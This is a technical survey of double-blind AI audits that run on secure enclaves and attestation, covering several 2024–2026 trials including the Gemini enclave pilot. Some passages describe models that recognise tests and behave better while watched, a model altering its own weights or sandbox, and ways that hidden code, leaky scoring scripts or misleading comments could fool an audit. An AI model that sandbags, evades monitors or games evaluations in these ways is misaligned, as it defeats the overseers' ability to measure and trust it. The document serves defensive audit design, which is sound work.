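| User | The program uses the memory only for the test, gives transcripts to nobody outside the agreement, and deletes everything at the end | The key to the copy of the memory |

Suppose the host installed new GPU firmware the night before the test. The confidential virtual machine finds a hash that is not on its list and shuts down. This only delays the test, because the weights and the memory stay encrypted on the disk and the questions are still on the auditor's computer. Nobody can tell from the hash alone whether the new firmware fixes a security flaw or introduces one. The parties would have to look up the version in NVIDIA's reference files, agree on a new list and start again.

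Or suppose everything matches except the hash of the weights, which the enclave can compute only after loading them. The developer has already released its key, but only to an enclave it had approved, so the weights are no less safe than before. The auditor should withhold the questions until the developer has explained the mismatch, even though the cause might be an innocent mistake, such as loading last week's version.

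The user is least able to check what is running, because few people could compile an operating system or judge a certificate chain. WhatsApp's users rely on their app to do the checking, but Meta writes both the app and the service. For an audit, the user would do better with a checking tool from a consumer organisation or another body with no stake in the result.

### What a valid report leaves open

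A valid report shows which software started on a genuine chip, but not whether that software is harmless. The WhatsApp audit describes two possible attacks that would have left the report valid. First, the system read some of its settings from files that the measurement did not cover. A malicious insider at Meta could have added a setting that loaded extra code, which might then have copied every message to another server. Second, the measurement omitted the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. A host could have used these tables to fake a device with access to the enclave's private memory. Meta now restricts the settings and includes the tables in the measurement.

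Software can also change after it starts. Hugenroth and colleagues stress that the hardware guarantees the software only up to start-up. Gloria Z gives the example of an attacker who takes over the kernel and replaces programs while the machine is running. Trask and colleagues speculate that if an advanced model tried to alter its own weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. This would require repeatedly measuring the software while it runs, not only at start-up.

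A report also proves nothing if someone has obtained the chip's signing key, and it does not show where the machine is. WhatsApp's app originally accepted any genuine AMD chip of the right type, so an attacker could have used a compromised chip anywhere to impersonate the service. Meta now logs the identities of the chips it has authorised. This narrows the possibilities to known chips, but the report still does not show which room they are in or who can enter it. C8s therefore openly relies on whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. An auditor who wants the test to run outside the developer's premises will need an inspection or an assurance from the company that owns the building.

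### Are the tested weights the deployed weights?

A developer could pass every check so far and still substitute a better-behaved model for the test. The usual remedy is a commitment, in which the developer computes *c* = Commit(*W*; *r*) from its weights *W* and a random number *r*, and publishes *c*. A good scheme is hiding, meaning that *c* reveals nothing about *W*, and binding, meaning that the developer cannot later present different weights that fit the same *c*. An ordinary hash is usually enough for weights, because nobody could guess billions of numbers. A user's memory might be only a few short sentences, so it would need the random number to prevent someone from testing guesses against the published hash.

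*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) turns this idea into a full procedure. An enclave loads the encrypted model, runs the test, and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the score. Later, a second enclave runs the model for the public. It fetches the statement from a public log, hashes the weights that the developer loads, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the statement. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the user's prompt and the test score, so a user with a complaint can prove which model gave the answer.

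Hashing a large model for every question would be wasteful, so the system described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up and refers to that hash in all later statements. WhatsApp's service already does part of this at scale. Meta keeps its models private but logs their hashes, and an enclave checks each model against the log before loading it.

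Weights fine-tuned for one person are harder to check because no public version exists to compare them with. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) requires the provider to publish a hash of the base model before fine-tuning begins. Checks on successive training steps then link the final weights to that base model and to the customer's data. In *VRMaaS* (2026), a provider uses a mathematical proof instead of an enclave to show that it computed a result with the weights it had registered. The system is for reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Gloria Z notes that proofs of this general kind slow a model down by several orders of magnitude, so they are unlikely to suit a large assistant soon.

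These methods share some limits. Comparing hashes works only if the public service also runs in an enclave, and it covers only the enclaves that someone checks. As Gloria Z points out, the host could start a second virtual machine with a different model, and attestation of either one would not reveal the other. The check therefore has to happen on every user's connection, as it does in WhatsApp, not just during an audit.

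The hash must also be computed in a way that distinguishes different models. Gloria Z warns that a careless method, such as one that does not fix the order of the weights, could give two quite different models the same hash even if the hash function has no flaw. To save memory, developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, but this changes the hash. Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but this does not prove that the two behave the same way. In their trial, a 4-bit version of a Llama model scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, against 58.9% for a 16-bit version, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in.

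The same weights can behave differently with a different system prompt, safety filter or method of searching the memory, so the list of hashes for the 400 conversations would have to include all of these. Checking that the copy of the memory is genuine is a separate problem, which a hash of the weights doesn't solve.

Finally, a developer can cheat even when the tested model and the public model are identical. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) showed that a developer who knows the test questions can construct training data that produces a model suited to them. One such model reached 99% accuracy in the audit but about 30% on new examples of the same kind. The commitment did not prevent this, because the model was never switched. Of nine published auditing schemes reviewed in the paper, at least six were wholly or partly vulnerable to this attack.

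The proposed solution is to make the test data independent of the model. The developer should commit to its weights first, and the auditor should then choose the questions and keep them secret. An enclave makes the auditor's part easier, and it might also let the auditor reuse the questions the following year if the results have not revealed too many of them.

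## Proposed designs for running a secret test on secret weights

Attestation is most useful when everyone can read the software before agreeing to it. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle from cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could load an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, outputs the name of the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Each would read the program, check its measurement and send in their balance.

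An AI audit is harder because the parties need to keep their programs secret as well as their data. The developer's inference code may reveal how the model works, and the auditor's scoring code may reveal what the auditor is testing for.

An enclave protects the auditor and the developer from the host but not from each other, so either could use its secrecy to cheat. The auditor's scoring script might read the model's weights and hide them in the results file. The developer's inference code might detect a test and switch to a more cautious model. Detection would be easy in an enclave that serves no ordinary users.

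*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that secret questions guard against a developer that trains a model to behave safely only on specific tasks. But the model might still have learned to recognise the general style of a test it has never seen. Nobody could find this ability by reading code, because it would be in the weights.

### Five places to put the trust

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes five ways to run a private benchmark. They differ in whom the participants must trust and in who sees the model's weights *w* and the questions during the test. All five compute the model's accuracy, (*z*<sub>1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>t</sub>)/*t*, where *t* is the number of questions and *z*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the model gives the correct answer *l*<sub>i</sub> to question *x*<sub>i</sub> and 0 if it doesn't.

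| Arrangement | Who sees the weights | Who sees the questions | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor uses the developer's API | The developer | The auditor and the developer | The developer |
| The auditor runs an open model itself | Everyone | The auditor | The auditor |
| A third party runs the test | The developer and the third party | The auditor and the third party | The third party |
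| An enclave runs the test | The developer | The auditor | The chip maker, and the software in the enclave |
| The two sides compute the result jointly, using cryptography | The developer | The auditor | Each other, to follow the protocol |

A question with one correct answer needs only a simple scoring program. Both sides can read the program, so extra lines that copied weights would be easy to spot. The auditor's 200 conversations have no single correct answer. Judging whether medical advice is dangerous takes more complex code, perhaps with a second model as the judge, and the auditor may want to keep that code secret. None of the five arrangements deals with a model that recognises the test, because each measures whatever model the developer supplies.

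### One score and a public register

The Attestable Audits protocol from Schnabl and colleagues has three steps. It certifies a compressed copy of the model if the original is too large, audits the model and logs the result, and serves the public only the audited model. The protocol assumes that the auditor shows its test code and questions to a regulator but not to the developer. To limit what can leave the enclave during the audit, the enclave runs the test in a sandbox and outputs one overall result.

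The sandbox prevents either side's code from changing the enclave's own software or the hashes it has already recorded. A script that copied weights could leak only as much of them as fits in the overall score. The regulator might also notice the extra lines of code, though the developer would have to trust the regulator to look for them.

The hash check in the last step shows whether the deployed model differs from the one tested. It doesn't catch a model that detects tests and behaves differently during them, because that model's hash is the same in testing and deployment.

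Schnabl and colleagues also start every user session in a fresh enclave with blank memory and no permanent storage, so that one user's prompts cannot affect another's session. An assistant that remembers its user would lose that memory between sessions, so for the 400 conversations, the enclave would have to load the same frozen copy of the memory before each run that uses it.

The team suggests repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can later choose which manufacturer to trust. This would make the score more credible but the secrets less safe, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the weights and the questions.

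### Hidden code that can call only approved functions

If there is no regulator to read the secret code, a program can check it instead. *In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* addresses an early form of this problem, in which a data owner wants to confirm that a secret program obeys a privacy policy, but the program's owner will not show the code.

Trask and colleagues propose a version for AI audits. They observe that any program is made up of smaller functions, the smallest of which contain no trade secrets. A model's inference code might be valuable, but much of it could be calls to public libraries such as PyTorch, which has a function that adds two arrays of numbers. If the hidden code calls only functions this harmless, it cannot send anything out of the enclave.

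In this procedure, each party uploads its code with the secret parts blacked out. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. Each party then reads the visible code and approves or rejects it, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve. The parties choose in advance whether one or both will receive the result. PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the exchange.

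Neither side can see the other's real assets while writing its code, so each can supply a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise on. The party that rents the enclave can turn it off but has no other special powers.

The approved list has to exclude indirect ways of sending data out as well as network connections. For example, a hidden scoring script could leak data by saving a file to a folder that another program uploads. It could also use arithmetic to hide part of a weight in the last digits of an average, so the visible code should round the result before releasing it.

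An approved list gives much less protection against code that detects a test. PyTorch has a standard function for choosing between two values according to a condition, which has legitimate uses in ordinary models. Hidden code could use it to select a more cautious set of weights whenever a prompt looked like a test question, and every call would be on the list. The auditor would therefore also need evidence that the public service runs the same hidden code, which means comparing hashes again.

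The method was also hard to apply in full. In the 2026 trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, replacing all of the model's proprietary functions with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work, so some of the code was neither inspected nor on the approved list. AVERI, a research institute that acted as the auditor, knowingly accepted this, which meant the secrecy of its questions depended partly on trust in Google's code.

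### Access to the model's internals

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will give reassuring answers even if the enclave keeps the questions secret. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, wants auditors to study the computations behind the answers as well. Its paper *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes testing on the developer's premises as preferable but currently unfeasible, so it explores ways to secure remote tests.

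*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, Pour Demain's newer design from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, adds two layers to an enclave. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" lets the auditor take measurements inside the model without reading its weights. An egress pipeline controls which measurements may leave the enclave, to limit how much of the model they could reveal.

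*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists four kinds of access that the interface would allow. The auditor could record activations, the intermediate values a model computes, or alter them while the model runs, which is called steering. In a model made of many specialised parts, or "experts", the auditor could see which experts process each token. The auditor could also measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input.

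This access makes the egress pipeline essential, because activations can reveal weights. Much of a model's work is multiplying a list of numbers **x** by a matrix of weights *W* to get a new list **y** = *W***x**. Suppose **x** has *n* entries and the auditor's script records *n* linearly independent inputs with their outputs. If the inputs form the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs the columns of *Y*, then *W* = *YX*<sup>−1</sup>, apart from rounding errors. In a large model *n* might be several thousand, which a script could easily record. The pipeline would therefore have to release only summaries, or far fewer than *n* measurements, even if the auditor asks only for activations.

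The auditor could use steering to check whether the assistant's behaviour depends on recognising the test. It would compare the model's average activations on test-like and everyday conversations, and treat the difference as a rough internal signal for "this is a test". It would then subtract that signal while the model answers the 200 conversations again. If the assistant fails more often, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. The auditor would need to interpret this result carefully, because subtracting activations can also damage a model's general abilities.

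Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. It cites alignment tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that used steering.

Steering cannot detect inference code that swaps in a different model, because the measurements would come from the substitute, so the auditor still needs attestation to detect a swap. Pour Demain offers three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, to persuade more developers to take part. It considers the enclave hardware ready for use, but says the instrumentation still needs to be built and tested. It has run an existing interpretability tool on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave from Tinfoil, the company where McCann-Sayles and Verma work.

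### Separate compartments for each party

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each participant its own compartment inside the enclave, with its code and data supplied as a separate component. The participants all agree on a "Commitment Manifest", which lists them, their components, the channels through which data may pass between components, and the outputs that may leave. The virtual machine includes the manifest in its attestation, and nobody can change the manifest while the machine is running. The manifest therefore limits what the software can do after start-up, whereas an ordinary attestation only describes the software at start-up.

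The prototype enforces these limits with WebAssembly, a format for running programs in a sandbox, originally developed for web browsers. A WebAssembly program cannot open a file or a network connection unless it has been explicitly given that ability. Components share no memory and can communicate only through functions they have declared.

The design has an obvious place for the user as a third participant. For the 400 conversations, a manifest might allow only these transfers:

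- The auditor's component sends questions to the developer's inference component.
- The user's component sends the frozen memory to the inference component, in the 200 runs that use it.
- The inference component sends its answers to the auditor's scoring component.
- The scoring component sends the counts *b* and *c* out of the enclave.

The script could not copy the weights, because no channel connects the scoring component to them. It could read answers that might mention the user's health or possessions, but it could send out only two numbers. This restriction is stronger than inspecting the script for suspicious lines, since the developer would not need to understand the script. However, the inference component would still receive every question and could react to signs of a test.

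Thijsman and colleagues compare their system with Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, a Microsoft product for joint work on sensitive data. They report that the product controls what enters and leaves, but that the components inside appear to be visible to one another. Participants or administrators can also vote to change its rules. The team has applied for a patent on its design, so it has an interest in this comparison. But the distinction matters for an audit, because a rule that the developer and auditor could change together would not protect the user from both of them.

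The prototype runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP. A large model would also need a GPU, and the sandbox would have to control the connection to the GPU as strictly as the others.

An audit may also involve several stages, such as compressing the model, freezing the memory, running the test and serving the approved model to the public. *Cove*, also from ICML 2026, is a framework for connecting them. It treats each attested computation as a reusable part, whereas earlier projects built a new protocol for each type of audit and had to establish trust again whenever the parties or their data changed. Cove's open-source version for Intel TDX has run a confidential benchmark from start to finish.

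Reusable parts would reduce the legal and engineering work of each new audit, which Trask and colleagues identify as the main obstacle now. But reuse would not make a harmful part safe. If one stage contains a script that leaks weights, the signatures will record that the script ran but will not prevent the leak.

### A language model as the inspector

In a design known as an "auditor in a box", an open-weight language model inside the enclave decides whether secret code is acceptable. The developer and the auditor sign a plan that specifies the inputs, the model's instructions, the order of the steps and the permitted outputs. They then send their secrets directly to the enclave. The model reads everything, but deterministic code limits its output to a very short response, such as "approve" or "reject".

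For the 400 conversations, the model could check the scoring script for lines that copy weights and the inference code for special treatment of tests. This would help detect the hidden choice between two sets of weights, which an approved list of functions would miss, because a capable model can consider what code is for as well as which functions it calls. If the weights themselves encode a tendency to recognise tests, the model would not find it, because the weights are just billions of numbers.

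The inspector has to be open so that both sides can examine it, but a dishonest developer could then run an identical copy privately and try thousands of misleading code comments until the copy approved bad code. Requiring approval from several different models would make this harder.

The inspector could also reject innocent code by mistake. The accused party could then submit an explanation or further evidence to the same enclave, under instructions both sides had signed. A public record of rejections and appeals would show if someone kept resubmitting small variations, hoping to get one through.

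### How the designs compare

All of these designs require the parties to trust the chip maker. They differ in whom else the parties have to trust and how much each side can inspect.

| Design | Further trust needed | What each side can inspect | What leaves the enclave | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable audit | A regulator that reads the test code | The enclave's public software; the regulator also sees the test | One overall result and a signed record | A prototype with a small open model |
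| Approved functions | Whoever decides which functions are safe | The other side's code, except the hidden parts | The agreed result, to one or both sides | A trial with a Google model, with gaps in the list |
| Access to internals | Varies with the deployment layout | The agreed measuring tools | Filtered measurements | A demonstration with existing tools; the full interface is unbuilt |
| Separate compartments | The sandbox software | The manifest, but not the other components | Only the outputs in the manifest | A prototype on AMD processors |
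| Language model as inspector | The model's judgement | The plan and the inspecting model | A short verdict | A basic prototype |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have deployed. The gap is wider for personal assistants, because no published trial of these designs appears to have included a real user's memory.

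The designs protect much better against a script that steals data than against a model that recognises tests. An enclave can stop a script from sending data out without understanding the script, but a model can recognise a test without sending anything out. An auditor worried about both would probably want to combine separate compartments with a check that the public service runs the same model and code, and to add steering if the developer permits it.

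### Cryptography instead of trusted hardware

Three cryptographic methods could do some of an enclave's work without requiring trust in a chip maker's keys. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. *Secure multi-party computation* lets two parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own data secret. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with encrypted data that it cannot decrypt.

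| Method | Hides the weights from the auditor | Hides the questions from the developer | Shows that the agreed model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-party computation | Yes, but not the model's architecture | Yes | Not by itself |
| Homomorphic encryption | Fully only in special versions | Yes | Not by itself |

Proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM, a system from 2024, and found that one proof for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model took 388.3 seconds. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a 32-billion-parameter model for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving an answer takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating it, depending on the model. If each of the 400 conversations came to 4,096 tokens, proving them all would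 cost about $26.

Solberg's system also proves that the developer chose each word with the agreed random seed, so the developer could not keep generating answers until it got a safe one. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. The system requires a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. For one model, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Unless the developer served that version to the public, the auditor would be testing a slightly different assistant from the one people use.

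Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It works with a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4 and proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100, in windows of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof checks only one token, and the system does not check random sampling.

Neither system alone can provide a double-blind test, because the developer has to see a question to prove the answer. The parties could run the proof software inside an enclave. Someone who broke the enclave might then steal the secrets but could not fake the result.

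Multi-party computation hides the test questions. In a common method, the developer splits each weight *w* into a random number *r* and the remainder *w* − *r*, and gives one part to the auditor. Each part looks random by itself. The two sides can add numbers split this way without communicating, but multiplying them requires exchanging messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token.

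Rajore and colleagues measured the consequences with Llama-2 7B. Each test item took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long as in an enclave. The two machines exchanged almost 199,000 GB across 5,153 items, or roughly 39 GB per item. Sending that much over their 24-gigabit connection would take about 13 seconds, so the network probably accounted for most of the delay.

Those figures date from 2024, but the method behind them, Sigma, was still the main point of comparison for *FuseFSS* (2026), which runs on newer GPUs. Both systems assume that each party follows the protocol and only tries to learn what it can from the messages. This assumption fits poorly with an audit designed to catch a developer that cheats. Stronger protocols exist but are less efficient.

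Homomorphic encryption would let the auditor send encrypted questions to the developer and decrypt the answers itself, but it is still the slowest option. *MOAI* (2026) runs BERT, a small model that does not write replies, and takes 2.36 minutes on a GPU per input of up to 128 tokens, even when averaged over a batch of 256 inputs. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) takes just under 100 seconds to generate each token of a reply with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. At that speed, 400 answers of 300 tokens each would take about 139 days on one GPU.

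Even this figure excludes choosing the next token. According to *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), Yu and colleagues' system does not make that choice under encryption, so someone outside the encrypted computation has to supply the token. Keeping the choice encrypted as well took 78 minutes per token on an H100 before optimisation, using GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019.

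A user's memory would add another difficulty because the standard method does not support several clients who distrust one another, as Thijsman and colleagues note. If the memory and the questions were encrypted with the auditor's key, the auditor could decrypt both. Versions with several keys are often even slower.

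## Trial runs with real models and test sets

Between 2024 and 2026, four groups ran language models inside enclaves to test parts of a double-blind audit. Both sides brought real secrets only in the trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. None of the four trials included a user's memory, so at best they resemble the 200 conversations in the running example that the assistant would have without that memory.

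| Year | Participants | Model | Test | Hardware | Real secrets protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, OpenMined | GPT-2 | Five rows of public biology data | An H100 with AMD SEV-SNP, on Microsoft's cloud | None |
| 2025 | University of Cambridge | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Three public benchmarks | Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU | None |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind, AVERI, MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unreleased prompts from two sources | One H100 with Intel TDX, on Google's cloud | Weights, inference code, prompts and answers |
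| 2026 | Pour Demain, Tinfoil | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Reading the model's activations | Eight H200s | No secret weights |

### A rehearsal with public data

The UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it without showing each other their data. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for an Anthropic model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

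*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the set-up. Each organisation ran a "Datasite", a PySyft server that holds private files and accepts requests to use them. PySyft also ran in an enclave on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Before the three machines could exchange anything, the organisations had to change their firewall rules and approve each connection.

A researcher at either organisation could then look at mock files, with the same format as the real ones but invented contents, and write test code that worked on them. The researcher submitted the code with rules about its permitted inputs and outputs and when it could run. Both organisations read the code and signed their approval. The Datasites sent the model and the questions to the enclave, over encrypted connections, only after both had signed. The enclave ran the code, returned the result to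 the researcher and shut down. A shared log let both sides review every action.

Writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Some participants found the amount of technical detail unhelpful and asked for something simpler, like the padlock icon browsers show for an encrypted connection.

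The trial left some problems unsolved. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would be unacceptable for a secret model. NVIDIA's GPU protection was still in public beta. The team also warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal something about the model.

### Full benchmarks without a GPU

Schnabl and colleagues built their Attestable Audits prototype on Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU access, so they chose a small version of Llama 3.1. They compressed it to four bits per weight, but it still produced only about two tokens per second. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice knowledge questions, summarising, and conversations that invite toxic replies.

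The most useful part of their experiment compares the same compressed model in the enclave and on two ordinary virtual machines. An auditor needs this comparison because a score from an enclave is of little use if running the model there changes its answers. The model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, and 52.6% and 48.6% on the ordinary machines. The team attributes the differences to randomness in how the model generates text. The rates of toxic replies were also close, at 2.4% in the enclave and 2.0% and 1.7% on the ordinary machines.

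The knowledge test also had a scoring problem. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 57.4% when the team left out answers that its program could not interpret, so the program must have failed on about one answer in ten. The team could see this because it had access to everything, but in a secret test that releases a single number, a developer might be blamed for a low score partly caused by the auditor's scoring script. For the 400 conversations, the script should therefore also output the number of answers it could not score, with and without memory.

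With Nitro Enclaves, everyone in the system also has to trust Amazon, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge. Amazon designs the security hardware and runs the cloud, so it could carry out an attack without the help of a separate chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues expect the protocol to work on Intel and AMD processors and on confidential GPUs, but left that for future work. They also found that enclave platforms often had sparse documentation and few convenient software libraries, which would slow down a small auditing organisation trying to repeat the work.

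### Gemini and the unreleased questions

Google DeepMind announced the Gemini trial on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as the first such trial of a proprietary, frontier-class model. In the first of two tests, AVERI, the research institute, used prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

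MLCommons took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, its safety benchmark, which no model had ever processed. The prompts cover weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote them had signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and the prompts were not widely shared even with the working groups that defined the hazards. Running them once through an ordinary API would have exposed them to the model's developer and undone much of the effort to keep them secret.

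The test ran in Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service that runs agreed software on a locked-down operating system inside a confidential virtual machine. At start-up, Google streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave. The weights had to fit in the 80 GB of memory on a single H100, so the model was fairly small by 2026 standards. The test code sent prompts to Google's model server through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine without using a network.

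Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps.

| Step | What happens | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the auditor gathers its prompts and test code, and they agree to work together | Negotiation |
| 2 | One of them rents and starts the enclave | Engineering |
| 3 | Each asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software | Automatic, once each knows which hash to expect |
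| 4 | If necessary, they exchange a mock model or mock prompts to practise on | Engineering |
| 5 | Each uploads its private files and its code, with any secret parts blacked out | Automatic |
| 6 | Each reads the visible parts of the other's code and approves or rejects it | Code review |
| 7 | The enclave runs the approved code and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it | Automatic |

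One weakness is that the private files enter the enclave before the parties approve the code. Until approval, the weights and prompts are in the same enclave, and both sides depend on PySyft to prevent unapproved use. A serious flaw in PySyft could expose both. The order in the 2024 trial was safer because the Datasites kept the files until both organisations had signed.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither auditor could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. AVERI encrypted the prompts itself and decrypted the answers, which its staff then judged. This differs from the general design that Trask and colleagues describe, in which the enclave sends the evaluator only aggregate figures.

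Human judges are a reasonable choice for questions about weapons or self-harm, because a simple script would often misjudge the answers. They would be much harder to justify for the 400 conversations, because the assistant would draw on one person's memory in half of them, and staff who read its answers could learn about that person's health, work or family. The auditor would need either an automatic judge inside the enclave or the user's explicit agreement that named people may read the answers.

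### Where the auditors still had to trust Google

Trask and colleagues openly report three compromises, all of which increased the trust that the auditors had to place in Google.

- **Hidden code.** Google did not replace all of Gemini's proprietary functions with open-source ones, so AVERI could not read all the code or confirm that the hidden parts were harmless.
- **The operating system.** Google publishes the source code of the Confidential Space operating system and the hashes to expect, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But nobody outside Google can reproduce the builds, so the auditors had to accept Google's assurance that the system in the enclave matched the published source.
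- **The attestation check.** A Google service verified and signed the enclave's report. If that service had vouched for an ordinary machine, the auditors might have had no independent warning.

The trial therefore demonstrated a weaker system than the one Trask and colleagues propose, in which outsiders can rebuild the operating system and each participant verifies the attestation for itself.

Google owned the model, ran the cloud, built the operating system, wrote the hidden code and checked the attestation. The 2024 trial was better arranged in this respect because the enclave's host, Microsoft, was neither the developer nor the auditor. The Gemini auditors could rely on Intel, NVIDIA and OpenMined being independent of Google, but none of them could check Google's hidden code.

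How much this matters depends on what an auditor is worried about. A common worry is that test prompts will accidentally end up in a log that someone later includes in training data. The trial probably protected well against that, since Google's usual API systems never received the prompts in readable form. It offered less protection against a deliberate attempt to read the prompts, because a few lines in the hidden code might have been enough to expose them. Google had little to gain from reading these prompts and would have risked a scandal. A developer would have a stronger motive if a regulator used the same kind of test to decide whether the developer could sell its model.

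The attestation check looks like the easiest of these compromises to remove. Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the checking services in 2024, but Trask and colleagues pointed out that any organisation the participants trusted could run one. AVERI or a national institute could do this. Opening or rewriting Gemini's hidden code would be much harder. An easier option might be an attestable build of code that one reviewer had read in confidence.

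### A test without published scores

The technical paper on the Gemini trial does not include test scores or the number of prompts. The announcements by Isaac and colleagues and by OpenMined do not include scores either.

Showing that the parties could complete the procedure did not require scores, but without them outsiders learned nothing about how safely Gemini behaved. They also cannot tell whether the model gave the same kinds of answers in the enclave as it gives to the public. The partners could have checked this as the Cambridge team did, by running some public prompts both inside and outside the enclave and publishing the comparison. The reserve prompts would have stayed secret.

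The trial also used a model and its server, which may lack the system prompt, safety filters or memory of a Google product.

The seven steps don't require anyone to publish a score. The developer and the auditor choose who receives the result, so a developer could agree to a test only if a bad result stays private. By contrast, the Cambridge protocol sends every result to a public log. Trask and colleagues begin their paper by asking whether the public can trust benchmarks. Keeping a result private does little to settle that, even if the enclave protects the test questions well.

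Fifteen of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the others belong to the trial's partner organisations. The paper describes the compromises openly, which makes the account more believable, but it does not mention any outside security review of the complete system.

### A larger model with public weights

The think tank Pour Demain tested a different kind of access on a much larger model, GLM-5.1, which anyone can download. It wanted to see whether an auditor could read a model's activations in an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave, described the run in June 2026.

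Pour Demain used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The tool attaches small Python programs called hooks to a model's layers. As each layer runs, its hook copies the activations for the auditor.

The hooks conflict with a common way to speed up models. Generating one token takes hundreds of separate GPU operations. To avoid sending them one by one, the processor usually records the sequence once and has the GPU replay it for each new token. A replay runs no Python, so the hooks would collect nothing. The tool therefore turns the recordings off, and the processor has to send each operation separately across the encrypted link. With the tool attached, GLM-5.1 ran roughly a third slower in confidential mode than outside it. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better version could turn off the recordings only for the layers being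 studied.

Pour Demain also demonstrated controls over who could use the tool and what data could leave. These controls would be crucial for a secret model, because enough activations can reveal its weights. A leak from GLM-5.1 would have harmed nobody, so the run is better evidence that the measurements work than that the controls would stop a determined thief.

It also left a hardware problem unsolved, because H200s do not encrypt the traffic between GPUs. A developer with secret weights would have to consider who could get physical access to the server. The Gemini trial avoided this problem by using one GPU, but that limited the size of the model.

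### Whether people or machines are holding audits back

Trask and colleagues argue that legal agreements and code review now hold back double-blind tests more than hardware speed does. The 2024 trial seems to support this, since work done by people took up about 96% of the call.

However, a test with GPT-2 and five rows of data needs very little computing. With thousands of prompts and a large model, computing would take much longer, while reading the code might take about the same time. The 28 minutes also appear to leave out the time each organisation spent getting internal permission, which the team had listed as something to measure. The paper on the Gemini trial does not give the hours spent on contracts, code review or computing. It supports its claim of low overhead with a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measurements from the trial.

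The argument rests mostly on the participants' experience. It is still plausible for a small model on one GPU, for which suitable machines can already be rented. But the trial also ran into trouble because nobody had time to rewrite Gemini's proprietary functions, a problem that neither a better contract nor faster hardware would have solved.

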